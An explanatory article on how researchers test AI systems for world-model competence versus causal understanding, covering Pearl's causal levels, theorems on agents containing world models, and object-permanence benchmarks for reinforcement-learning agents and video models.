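# How evaluators tell world-model competence from causal understanding in AI systems

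## What it means to track the world and to know what causes what

World-model competence and causal understanding are two abilities that researchers test for in AI systems such as language models, game-playing agents and video generators. World-model competence is the ability to keep an accurate account of an environment, including the parts out of view, and to predict how it will develop. Causal understanding is the ability to work out which variable or action produces an outcome, and to predict what happens when someone changes something from outside. Adults usually have both, but an AI system can succeed at either one without having the other.

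Suppose an experimenter drops a ball into the left of two boxes, shuts both lids and slides the boxes past each other until they have swapped places. A clockwork latch opens the lids, and a lever beside the boxes has no effect on them. The experimenter asks two systems where the ball is and whether pulling the lever would open the boxes. In every video the first system has watched, a man pulled the lever just before the lids opened, because he had heard the latch start to whirr. This system answers "on the right", which is correct, and "yes", which is wrong. The second system has pulled the lever itself at random moments and seen the lids stay shut. It correctly answers "no" about the lever but wrongly points to the left, where it last saw the ball.

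### States, observations and transitions

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, has standard terms for the first ability. The *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. Here it includes the ball's position and how far the latch has wound, but not the lever's colour. An *observation* is whatever reaches the system at that moment, such as a video frame or a line of text. The *hidden state* is the part of the state that the system cannot currently observe, which includes the ball's position once the lids close. *State tracking* means keeping a correct account of the state, including its hidden parts, as events unfold.

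The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for each current state and action, usually written P(s′ | s, a). In the box example, if the ball is on the left and the experimenter swaps the boxes, the ball is on the right with probability 1. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) combines these pieces into a partially observable Markov decision process, a loop in which the environment moves from state to state while the agent receives only partial observations. Because the agent can't see the whole state, it has to keep a *belief*, a probability for each state the environment could be in, and revise it after every observation. If a curtain falls and the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the boxes again, a system that tracks the ball correctly will give each side a probability of one half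 until somebody lifts a lid.

### Pearl's three levels

Much of the vocabulary for the second ability comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. *Association* questions are about what seeing one thing tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. *Intervention* questions are about what happens when we set a variable from outside, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. *Counterfactual* questions are about what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different, such as whether my headache would have gone if I hadn't taken the aspirin.

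All three can have different answers for the same machine. A hidden timer is on half of the time, and it alone lights a lamp. Next to the lamp is a lever with no wires behind it. A demonstrator who can see the timer presses the lever with probability 0.9 when the timer is on and 0.1 when it is off. Over 1,000 trials the expected counts are these:

| | Press | No press |
|---|---|---|
| Timer on, lamp lights | 450 | 50 |
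| Timer off, lamp stays dark | 50 | 450 |

The lamp lights in 450 of the 500 trials with a press (90%) and in 50 of the 500 without one (10%). At the level of association, these are the right probabilities for predicting the lamp while watching the demonstrator.

Now someone takes over from the demonstrator and presses the lever on every trial. The timer runs as before, so the lamp lights half of the time. It also lights half of the time if that person locks the lever so that nobody can press it. In Pearl's notation, where "do" marks a value set from outside, P(lamp | do(press)) and P(lamp | do(no press)) are both 0.5. The lever has no effect on the lamp, despite the gap of 80 percentage points in the records.

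The timer is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither causes the other. The machine can be written as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable's value from its causes and some chance. Here a coin toss sets the timer, the lever matches the timer nine times in ten, and the lamp always matches it. Seeing a press is therefore evidence about the timer, and through the timer about the lamp. Forcing a press replaces the lever's equation with a constant, so the press is no longer evidence about the timer.

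The arithmetic differs in one place only. Both calculations average the lamp's behaviour over the two settings of the timer. The associational one weights the settings by how common they are among presses:

P(lamp | press) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

The interventional one weights them by how common they are overall:

P(lamp | do(press)) = 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5

A third-level question is about a single past trial: if the demonstrator pressed and the lamp lit, would it have lit without the press? The lamp lights only when the timer is on, so the timer was on in this trial and the lamp would certainly have lit anyway. For a new trial without a press, the forecast is only 50%. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically looking ahead and counterfactual ones as looking back at an event that has already happened. The answer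 to a counterfactual question has to take into account what happened in that event.

An observer cannot get from the first level to the second just by watching the demonstrator and the lamp, however long they watch. A second machine shows why. It has no timer, and its demonstrator tosses a coin to decide whether to press the lever. The lever works, lighting the lamp on 90% of presses, and the lamp comes on by itself in 10% of the trials without a press. Over any number of trials, an observer who records presses and lamps gets the same 90% and 10% as on the first machine, but on this one forcing a press really does light the lamp 90% of the time.

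Experiments, too, can fail to distinguish machines that work differently. In a third machine, a hidden coin decides on each trial whether the lever works normally or backwards. When it works backwards, pressing it keeps the lamp dark and leaving it alone lights the lamp. The lamp lights half the time whether the press is forced or forbidden, as with the timer machine. But when the lamp lights after a forced press, it would have stayed dark without the press on this machine, whereas on the timer machine it would have lit anyway.

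In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from one level leave questions at higher levels undetermined. Answering those questions requires some knowledge of the causal structure, such as knowing that the timer is the only common cause of the press and the lamp. It also matters whether a system has acted or only observed, so they place reinforcement learning at the second level and ordinary learning from a fixed dataset at the first.

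### When a tracking failure looks like a causal one

A system that tracks the timer avoids the 90% error. Suppose it sees the timer's dial before a panel covers it, and knows that the timer switches on or off whenever a bell rings. It can then count the bells to sort its records by the timer's setting. Among the 500 trials with the timer on, the lamp lit in all 450 with a press and all 50 without one, so the lever makes no difference. A system that has lost count has only the pooled records, and will answer 90% if it treats them as a forecast about its own presses.

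That answer may mean only that the system lost track of the timer, but an evaluator is likely to conclude that it doesn't understand causes. Telling the system the timer's setting and asking again only partly helps, because association alone also gives the right answer once the setting is known. A correct answer then doesn't establish that the system distinguishes watching a press from making one. An answer of 50% from a system that cannot know the timer's setting is better evidence, unless the system answers 50% whenever it is unsure.

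*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) works through a puzzle with the same structure. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A sequence model (a system that learns to predict the next item in a record) learns from the expert's choices that the opened box always holds the prize. This works for predicting the expert, but it fails when the model chooses a box without knowing the contents. The model then chooses at random and still predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2, because it treats its random choice as an informed one. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and show that the model can avoid it either by treating its own actions as interventions or by observing which box holds the prize.

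Their expert never makes a mistake, so the second way out is harder for a learner than it looks from the formula. The expert's records contain no case of anyone opening the wrong box, and the learner has to get that case from somewhere else. In the lever example, the demonstrator lapsed in 50 trials, not pressing the lever while the timer was on, and those trials let a good tracker see the lamp come on by itself.

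### Two things that go by the name "world model"

The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality that it can use to try out alternatives. Researchers have never agreed on a single meaning for the term, and two of the meanings in use affect what a test can establish.

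In the narrower use of the term, a world model is a representation of states. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, ask roughly whether some simple function can read the state of the world off a network's internal activity. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network encodes the robot's position on a floor plan. They deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work. On their account, accurate prediction isn't enough, because a program that looks up the next tic-tac-toe position in a stored table is always right but has no model of the game.

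In the wider sense, common in reinforcement learning, a world model also predicts transitions, so an agent can run it forward and compare plans. Oh (2026) starts from this sense in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* and criticizes the literature for using the term inconsistently. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into models for understanding the present and models for predicting the future. This division differs slightly from the one between the narrower and wider senses, because it places the learned transition models of reinforcement learning among the models for understanding the present.

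A system can predict transitions without knowing what causes them. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, uses the solar system to describe a scale of models proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT. A map shows the order of the planets. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Neither can be used to work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier, which requires a simulator that includes gravity. A system like an orrery would do very well on any test in which events run their usual course.

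However, a transition function that is correct for every state and every action does contain answers to second-level questions, at least about the actions the agent can take. Much therefore depends on how the system learned the function. A predictor trained on the demonstrator's records, with no timer in its state description, will predict that the useless lever works 90% of the time. Theorems about how much of the transition function a capable agent must have learned also concern this wider sense. Confusing the two senses can mislead in practice because they fail in different ways. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the example of a video generator that produces strikingly realistic futures but loses hidden state or gets the effects of interventions wrong.

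### Where the tests come from

Psychologists designed the first tests of both abilities to study children. Jean Piaget covered an attractive toy with a cloth and watched whether the infant lifted it. Infants younger than about nine months did not, and Piaget concluded that they lacked *object permanence*, which means treating a hidden object as still existing in a definite place. Later researchers objected that the search requires two coordinated actions, one on the cloth and one on the toy, and that infants learn to chain actions at about the same age. A younger infant might therefore know where the toy is but be unable to retrieve it.

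The objection depends on the difference between competence, which is the ability a system or a child has, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A capable child or system can still perform badly because of clumsy hands, a short memory or a misread instruction. One that lacks the ability can perform well by using a shortcut, a simple rule that happens to pass the test.

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, tested infants without relying on their hands, by measuring how long they looked. They showed 21 infants a screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees until the infants lost interest, then placed a box behind it. In one event the screen rose, hid the box, and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the other it swung through the full arc, as if the box were no longer there. The infants looked longer at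 the second event, although they had already tired of that motion. A separate group of 22 infants, tested with the box off to one side, showed no overall preference. To be surprised by the full swing, an infant has to keep the hidden box in mind and expect one solid object to stop another. A positive result therefore supports both abilities at once, but a negative result would not have shown which was missing. This interpretation is still open to dispute. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, tested a fuller set of combinations and attributed the looking times to preferences for novel and familiar displays.

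The study of causal understanding has a similar precursor in Gopnik and Sobel's *Detecting blickets* (2000). They gave children aged two to four a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects are placed on it. The children rarely classified an object merely by its association with the light.

Much of the method for adapting such tests to machines came from research on animals. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) adopts the rule from comparative psychology that a task should require only the skill being tested and basic functions the animal is already known to have. It sorts 300 tasks in a simulated arena into ten categories, with separate ones for object permanence and causal reasoning, so that each agent gets a profile of scores. The causal category covers planning ahead where actions have consequences, which is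 a looser standard than distinguishing an intervention from an association.

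## What success at a task proves about an agent's model of the world

Before building a test, an evaluator has to decide what a pass would show. A robot that delivers parcels for a month may have a model of the building, or it may only be following a line on the floor. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent agents could do without internal models, because the world is its own best model.

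People who disagree with Brooks often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, usually summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than this, because any fixed rule for choosing actions counts as a model, even one that picks the same action in every state. They prove a stronger result about agents that can reach many different goals. An earlier theorem, by two of the same researchers, covers agents that keep performing well when somebody changes the environment. An evaluator can compare the conditions of these two later theorems with a planned test.

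### Reading a model off an agent's choices

In the 2025 theorem, the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state in full. The agent can get from any state to any other and always has at least two actions available, and the transition probabilities never change. "World model" here means an approximation to the transition function with a limit on the error, which is the wider of the term's two senses.

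A goal is something the agent must bring about now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence (go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher) or a choice (fix the machine or find an engineer). The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that picks an action based on the goal and the history so far.

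An agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest chance that any policy could achieve. If the best policy would get the machine fixed or the engineer alerted 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 does so at least 54% of the time.

Nothing in this definition mentions a model, but an evaluator can extract one by offering the agent bets on the environment. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp half of the time, and the evaluator wants to know whether the agent has learned this. The evaluator sets a goal that the agent can meet in either of two ways:

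- step left, then press the button 25 times, with the lamp lighting at most k times
- step right, then press the button 25 times, with the lamp lighting more than k times

The agent resets the lamp between presses and can't influence how often it lights, so its performance depends only on whether it picks the likelier option. Its first step shows which option it picked. It should step right when k is 5 and left when k is 20. The evaluator raises k from zero and notes where the agent switches from right to left. An optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, so dividing the switching point by 25 gives an estimate of the probability that the lamp lights. The evaluator can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition function from the agent's first moves alone.

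An imperfect agent can vary slightly in where it switches. At k = 11, the options have chances of 34.5% and 65.5%. Taking the worse one would give the agent just over half of the best possible success rate, which δ = 0.1 rules out. At k = 12 the options are exactly even, and at k = 13 the percentages are reversed. The agent therefore has to switch at 12 or 13, so the evaluator's estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

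The general guarantee is looser, since it has to hold for any environment and any failure rate below 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate. A goal with 25 trials has depth 51 because it has one sub-goal for the first step and two for each trial. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. With 100 trials, the depth is 201 and the maximum error falls to √(0.5 / 180), or about 0.053.

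Depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must still have the probability right to within 0.05 if it maintains that rate to depth 2,001. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.01, the error limit at depth 201 and δ = 0.1 is slightly more than 0.01, so an agent could treat the outcome as impossible and still be within the limit. An evaluator who worries about a rare disaster therefore can't infer from an agent's general competence that its model treats the disaster as possible.

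The proof requires the agent to be good at only a small family of either-or goals, roughly one for each value of k, rather than at every goal of depth n. An agent that chooses by some arbitrary rule may also switch at some value of k, and the evaluator can divide that value by 25 too, but the result doesn't show what the agent has learned. So the evaluator needs evidence that the agent is good at these goals as well as a record of its choices.

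Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents at each level. For the least experienced agents and goals of depth 10, the recovered probabilities were off by 0.171 on average. For the most experienced agents and depths of 200 or more, the average error was 0.031. Deeper goals reduced the error only slightly for the least experienced agents, from 0.171 at depth 10 to 0.155 at depth 600.

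The procedure still worked on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. This is encouraging for its use on real agents. However, these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair check that it can recover a model known to be there. The claim that agents built without a model acquire one rests on the proof, not on this experiment.

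### Why one-step tasks are not enough

The guarantee requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal at every goal it must reach with its next action, its choices for those goals don't constrain any transition probability.

An agent only needs to rank its actions to choose well one step ahead. If one lever works 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent should pull the first, just as it should if the figures are 2% and 1%. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. A longer sequence of the right kind forces the agent to weigh one lever's chance of working against its chance of failing repeatedly, and a ranking is not enough for that.

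A perfect score on single moves, each with its own immediate target, doesn't show that an agent has an excellent model of the world, although the agent may have one.

### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

The earlier theorem is about a different kind of success, which is continuing to make good decisions after a *distributional shift*, a change in the process that generates what the agent sees. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must know to do this, and gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. The doctor knows what the treatment was, but can't relearn the job by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To judge which patients are most at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

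The shifts in the theorem are interventions on single variables. Each one fixes a variable or transforms its value, for example by moving an object to the left. An experimenter can also choose among several interventions at random. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no practice with it. For almost all tasks of this kind, an agent that decides optimally under every such shift must have learned the causal relationships, and their probabilities, among all the variables that affect its success.

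As with the either-or goals, the proof relies on finding the point where the agent's decision changes. The experimenter mixes two interventions in varying proportions and finds the mixture at which the best decision switches. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered causal model may miss some weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions.

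An agent's good decisions under enough interventions almost always determine what every intervention would do. This is surprising, since the experimenter sees only one decision each time and yet can recover causal relations between variables that the agent never observes. The result is nearly the reverse of Bareinboim and colleagues' *causal hierarchy theorem* about Pearl's levels, under which passive records almost never determine what every intervention would do. "Almost never" here means, loosely, that somebody who drew a causal model at random would have no chance of hitting an exception. Even good decisions under enough interventions leave counterfactual questions, at Pearl's third level, unanswered.

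Richens and Everitt's theorem requires an agent to cope with shifts to every variable in the environment, and no test could try all of those shifts. They expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts has learned some of the causal structure, though less of it. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image or assessing a patient. It doesn't cover playing a game, although they expect the result to extend to such tasks.

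### A lamp and a sensor

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. This difference matters for separating world-model competence from causal understanding. Their argument concerns two variables that change at the same moment, such as the states of a lamp and a light sensor.

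A lamp and a sensor are always either both on or both off. Pressing a button leaves both on with probability 0.8, and waiting leaves both off. The button could be wired to switch on the lamp, whose light then triggers the sensor, or to trigger the sensor, which then switches on the lamp.

| | Lamp drives sensor | Sensor drives lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Press the button | Both on, 80% | Both on, 80% |
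| Wait | Both off | Both off |
| Cut the sensor's power, then press | Lamp on, 80% | Lamp stays off |
| Take out the bulb, then press | Sensor stays off | Sensor on, 80% |

The first two rows are the transition function, and they are the same for both wirings. An agent that knows only these rows can plan for any goal in the ordinary environment, such as turning the lamp on three times and then keeping it dark. It doesn't need to know which device drives the other, and it couldn't find out no matter how many times it pressed the button.

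Now suppose somebody cuts the sensor's power and asks the agent for light. The agent can either press the button or try a second lamp across the room, which works half of the time, but it can't do both. If the first lamp drives the sensor, the agent should press the button, which gives an 80% chance of light. If the sensor drives the first lamp, the button is useless and the agent should cross the room. An agent that chooses correctly under both wirings, and can tell which one it faces only from what it has learned, must have learned something that isn't in the first two rows.

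The word "strictly" also requires that whatever an agent needs for new goals is already part of what it needs for new environments. Richens and Everitt show that a full causal model supports good decisions for any objective, but only for single decisions that don't change the environment, while the 2025 theorem is about long sequences of actions. The comparison therefore combines results from two different settings. The lamp and the sensor show, without relying on that step, that an agent can be perfect at new goals while lacking causal knowledge.

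Neither theorem establishes the reverse case, in which an agent knows what causes what but loses track of where things are. The goal-reaching agent sees the whole state at every step, so it never has to track anything hidden.

### What an agent learns from its own actions

A transition function is already enough to answer second-level questions about the agent's own actions. For example, the first two rows of the table show that pressing the button raises the chance of light from zero to 80%. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a transition function holds some causal information, and they leave open how much causal knowledge a goal-reaching agent must have.

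The transition function doesn't include the effects of interventions that aren't among the agent's actions. If the agent could cut the sensor's power, the third row would be part of the transition function, and an agent that was good at long goals would have to know it. The line between the two kinds of knowledge therefore depends on what the agent can do.

Two similar-looking tests can support different claims about an agent. Asking what happens when the agent presses a button tests its transition function, including the causal knowledge in it. To test for causal understanding beyond that, an evaluator has to change something the agent's own actions could never change, and check that nobody changed it during training either.

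### Hidden states and random choices

Richens and colleagues' theorem has two other limits. First, it proves that the agent's policy encodes a transition function, but not that the agent uses one, for instance to plan. A lookup table that lists the right move for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem, because an evaluator could recover the same probabilities from it. Second, failure doesn't show that an agent lacks a world model, because an agent that knows its environment but plans badly may still fail the either-or goals.

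The assumption of full observation is more serious for anyone interested in hidden objects. Cifuentes (2026) drops it in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, along with the assumption that the agent never chooses at random. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent with a higher rate could pick between the two options at random every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. Allowing randomness also raises the error limit. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.189 with 25 trials and 0.079 with 100, compared with 0.105 and 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

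The extension to partial observation holds even when every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. After its first move, the agent can act at random until it has taken the right action in the right state as many times as the goal requires. It may never know which state it is in or that it has met the goal. It only needs to know the transition probabilities to choose its first move correctly. The result is therefore about transitions, and an agent could satisfy it without tracking states at all.

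Cifuentes points out that the conclusion can fail if the goals refer to observations instead. If everything looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals optimally without knowing any transition probabilities. A time limit might also break the proof. Most tests with hidden objects require the agent to find something reasonably soon, so the theorem is of little use to evaluators in those tests.

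Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough. The evaluator can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, such as three lit lamps in a row or five dark ones, and vary the length of each run. This is much easier to turn into a test than a goal that covers every possible order of 25 results.

### Agents with uneven skills

A single failure rate for all goals describes real agents poorly. For example, an online shopping agent may browse well but fail whenever it has to log in. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent is suboptimal and chooses actions based only on the current state and goal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for goals of every depth. This is consistent with the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it suggests that agents will rarely satisfy that theorem's premise over long horizons.

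Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends on that transition alone. For failure rates below one half, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this limit is 0.043 at depth 51 and 0.034 at depth 201, both tighter than the original limits. But the second term stays at 0.031 at every depth, so the original limit is tighter for goals deeper than about 530.

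The procedure also takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether it falls in the range that the agent's choices imply. An evaluator who wrote the simulator knows this probability, but nobody knows it for an agent working on the open web. Where the method can be used, it leads to a more modest and more believable claim, such as that the agent's model is right about how often the login step works, even if it is wrong about the rest of the site.

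### What an agent has to remember

The theorems so far assume an agent that knows which goal or environment it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) notes that Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan also assumed this when they extended the causal theorem in 2025 to tasks in which actions change the environment. The agent in the 2026 paper has to work out from its own history which of several environments it is in, so the environment's identity is a hidden state.

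If two environments look the same at some point but call for different actions there, any agent that performs nearly optimally in both must provably have different memory contents at that point. Otherwise it would choose the same way in both and be wrong in one. Its memory doesn't have to distinguish environments that never call for different actions. To test whether an agent tracks something hidden, an evaluator therefore needs a point where the agent's view is the same but the right action depends on what is hidden.

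Yamin and colleagues built such a case, ForkWorld, in which a corridor leads to a fork with one exit above and one below. The agent can see which exit it should reach, but not whether its up and down controls are normal or swapped. An agent without memory succeeded in 19% of episodes. Committing to either branch would have given it 50%, so the theorem explains only part of this failure. The rest came from training that left the agent failing to commit to a branch. An agent with a record of its last few positions and moves reached 88%, and two recurrent agents, which carry a running memory, reached 75% and 78%. A recurrent agent that was told whether the controls were swapped also reached only 78%, so the recurrent agents' remaining errors probably come more from difficult training than from missing information.

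The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from each agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the first arrival at the fork, it did no better than chance for any agent, because nothing in the corridor indicates whether they were swapped. After an agent had entered a branch and come back, accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% for the agents with memory and stayed at 50% for the one without.

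A second theorem connects this memory to a transition function. If the memory also holds enough to predict how well the agent could do at a set of extra goals, each of which tests what happens one step ahead, an evaluator can decode the local effects of actions from it. In ForkWorld, a decoder using one recurrent agent's memory got the next position at the fork wrong 17% of the time, against 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

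## Testing whether a system keeps track of objects it cannot see

The easiest way to test whether a system tracks hidden state is to hide an object. The evaluator shows the system a ball, hides it behind a screen, waits or moves something, and then asks for a response that depends on the ball. An agent in a simulated room can fetch the ball. A model that predicts video can show a large prediction error if the ball is missing when the screen is removed. A model that generates video can produce the scene after the screen is removed.

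These responses are hard to interpret without controls. If the system also fails when the ball stays visible, its failure on the hidden version is no evidence about memory, because it may be unable to steer or may have misread the instructions. If the evaluator never shows the ball and the system still picks the right place more often than chance, some other cue is revealing the location. And if the ball leaves in plain view before the delay, a system that still looks behind the screen has only learned to look behind screens.

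### Existence, location and change

Suppose a ball is hidden under one of three cups. A system may expect the ball to be somewhere without knowing which cup covers it. It may also remember where the ball disappeared but lose track of it when someone slides the cup across the table. *Learning Object Permanence from Video* separates this case, in which a container carries the object, from cases where the object is just behind or inside something. Carried objects are especially hard to track because the system has to infer the hidden object's changing location from the container's movement.

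An object's condition can also change while it is hidden, as when a candle burns down behind a screen. A system needs only a record of past states to remember that the candle exists and where it stands, but it also needs a transition function to know how tall the candle is now. Many tests of "object permanence" check only existence and location, so it's worth checking which of these abilities a system needs to pass each test.

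### Fetching a hidden reward

The Animal-AI Environment is well suited to search tasks. In the current version of Beyret and colleagues' arena, the floor measures 40 by 40 units and the agent is one unit across. The agent moves forwards and backwards, turns, and earns rewards by touching coloured spheres. The experimenter can freeze the agent while a sphere drops out of sight, so that it can't just chase the sphere. The experimenter can also switch off the lights by sending the agent a black image.

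*Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of task from a battery of thousands built in this arena. In the cup task, the reward falls into one of three walled enclosures. The agent climbs a ramp into one of them and can't get out, so it can choose only once. In the grid task, the reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. In the "chick" tasks, adapted from an experiment on newly hatched chicks, the reward rolls from the centre towards one side and stops behind a wall. Each task has a control that keeps the layout but leaves the reward in view, either by making the walls transparent, removing them, or making the holes shallow.

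The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. PPO learns directly which actions pay off, while Dreamer-v3 also learns to predict how the environment will change. Each algorithm produced five agents with different training, from simple navigation tasks alone to mixtures that included some of the hidden-reward tasks. Thirty children aged four to seven played a subset of the tasks. For comparison there were agents that moved at random, and a "heuristic" agent that approached any reward it could see, avoided danger and walked round obstacles, but had no memory at all. These are the percentages of tasks passed, with the reward visible and then hidden:

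| | Cups | Grid | Chick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 13 / 7 | 9 / 3 | 7 / 3 |
| Heuristic agent | 42 / 11 | 58 / 4 | 68 / 49 |
| Dreamer, trained on all visible versions | 1 / 0 | 70 / 6 | 41 / 21 |
| Dreamer, trained on some of both | 6 / 7 | 21 / 6 | 27 / 25 |
| Children | 47 / 61 | 71 / 69 | 71 / 68 |

The grid task gives the clearest result. The first Dreamer agent did as well as the children when it could see the reward in the hole, and almost always failed when it couldn't. It could steer to a hole, so it most likely failed because it didn't remember which one held the reward. It had practised on the visible versions but not the hidden ones, which may account for part of the gap. In the cup task, the same agent passed only 1% of the visible versions, so we can't infer anything about object permanence from its score of zero on the hidden ones. The children's 47% on visible cups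 is a rough figure because it comes from a single task.

On the chick tasks, the heuristic agent found the hidden reward 49% of the time with no memory, probably because walking round the walls brought the reward into view. A Dreamer score of 25% is therefore weak evidence of object permanence. It is well above the random agents' 3%, but only about half of what an agent without permanence can achieve.

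Voudouris and colleagues chose the tasks to catch two further shortcuts. An agent can search from the place where it last saw the reward, without expecting the reward to exist while hidden. This works for cups and holes but fails in the chick tasks where the lights go out while the reward is still equally far from both walls. An agent can also pass many chick tasks by always going behind the largest wall, but this rule doesn't help with the three cups, which have equal walls, or the grid, which has none. An agent that combined both rules could pass most of the battery, so the most informative trials are blackouts with two equal walls, where only the direction the reward was rolling indicates where it went. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023), which fits ability profiles to results from this battery, calls agents that imitate permanence with such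 shortcuts "fraudsters".

Voudouris and colleagues concluded that only the children showed robust object permanence, and they limited this conclusion to the training they had used. The blackout trials require some updating of the reward's remembered position, because the reward keeps rolling in the dark. The cup and grid tasks require only remembering a location, because nothing moves after the reward lands.

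### Measuring a model's surprise

Baillargeon and colleagues measured how long infants looked at an impossible event. For a video model, evaluators use prediction error instead. The model receives some past frames and predicts what comes next, and the evaluator compares the prediction with the actual frames:

surprise = distance(prediction from past frames, actual future frames)

The evaluator slides this window along the clip and takes the average or maximum score. Given one possible and one impossible clip, the model passes if the impossible one scores higher.

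The IntPhys benchmark (Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2018), described in *IntPhys 2019*, groups clips in sets of four. Each clip begins with one or two objects. A screen rises to hide them, then falls to reveal one or two objects. Two of the clips are possible (1→1 and 2→2) and two are impossible (1→2 and 2→1). The possible pair contains exactly the same frames as the impossible pair, in a different order.

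A model that reacts only to how individual frames look fails this test. Suppose a model has no memory and gives 1 point of surprise to a scene with one object and 3 points to a scene with two. The two possible clips score 2 and 6, and the two impossible ones score 4 and 4. Both pairs total 8, so the model can't tell the possible clips from the impossible ones.

A model could still pass by comparing the first frame with the last. IntPhys therefore includes clips with two violations that cancel out, such as an object that vanishes and then returns. Riochet and colleagues suspected that some human participants had used this shortcut, because participants missed more of these violations when a screen hid them.

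The benchmark also separates visible violations from those hidden behind a screen. One of the first models tested on permanence had an error rate of 7% on visible violations and 52% on hidden ones, where guessing gives 50%. Averaging the two would have given an error rate of about 30% and suggested a partial grasp of permanence that the model didn't have. People made errors on 18% of the visible clips and 30% of the hidden ones.

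V-JEPA, a model from Meta, did much better. It predicts an internal summary of the missing part of a video rather than its pixels, so it can ignore unpredictable detail. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reported that V-JEPA picked the impossible clip in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other benchmarks.

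Garrido and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random settings to measure how much of a score comes from quirks in the videos. On the permanence clips of IntPhys, untrained networks scored 51% and a smaller V-JEPA model scored 86%. On GRASP's clips about physical support, untrained networks reached 58%, so 50% would have been the wrong baseline. However, the researchers chose the context length that gave the best result for each property, so their figures show what the model can do under favourable conditions.

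Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, then made the test harder. Its 1,416 videos have realistic scenes and longer periods out of view, and in some of them the camera looks away and back. Accuracy fell sharply:

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
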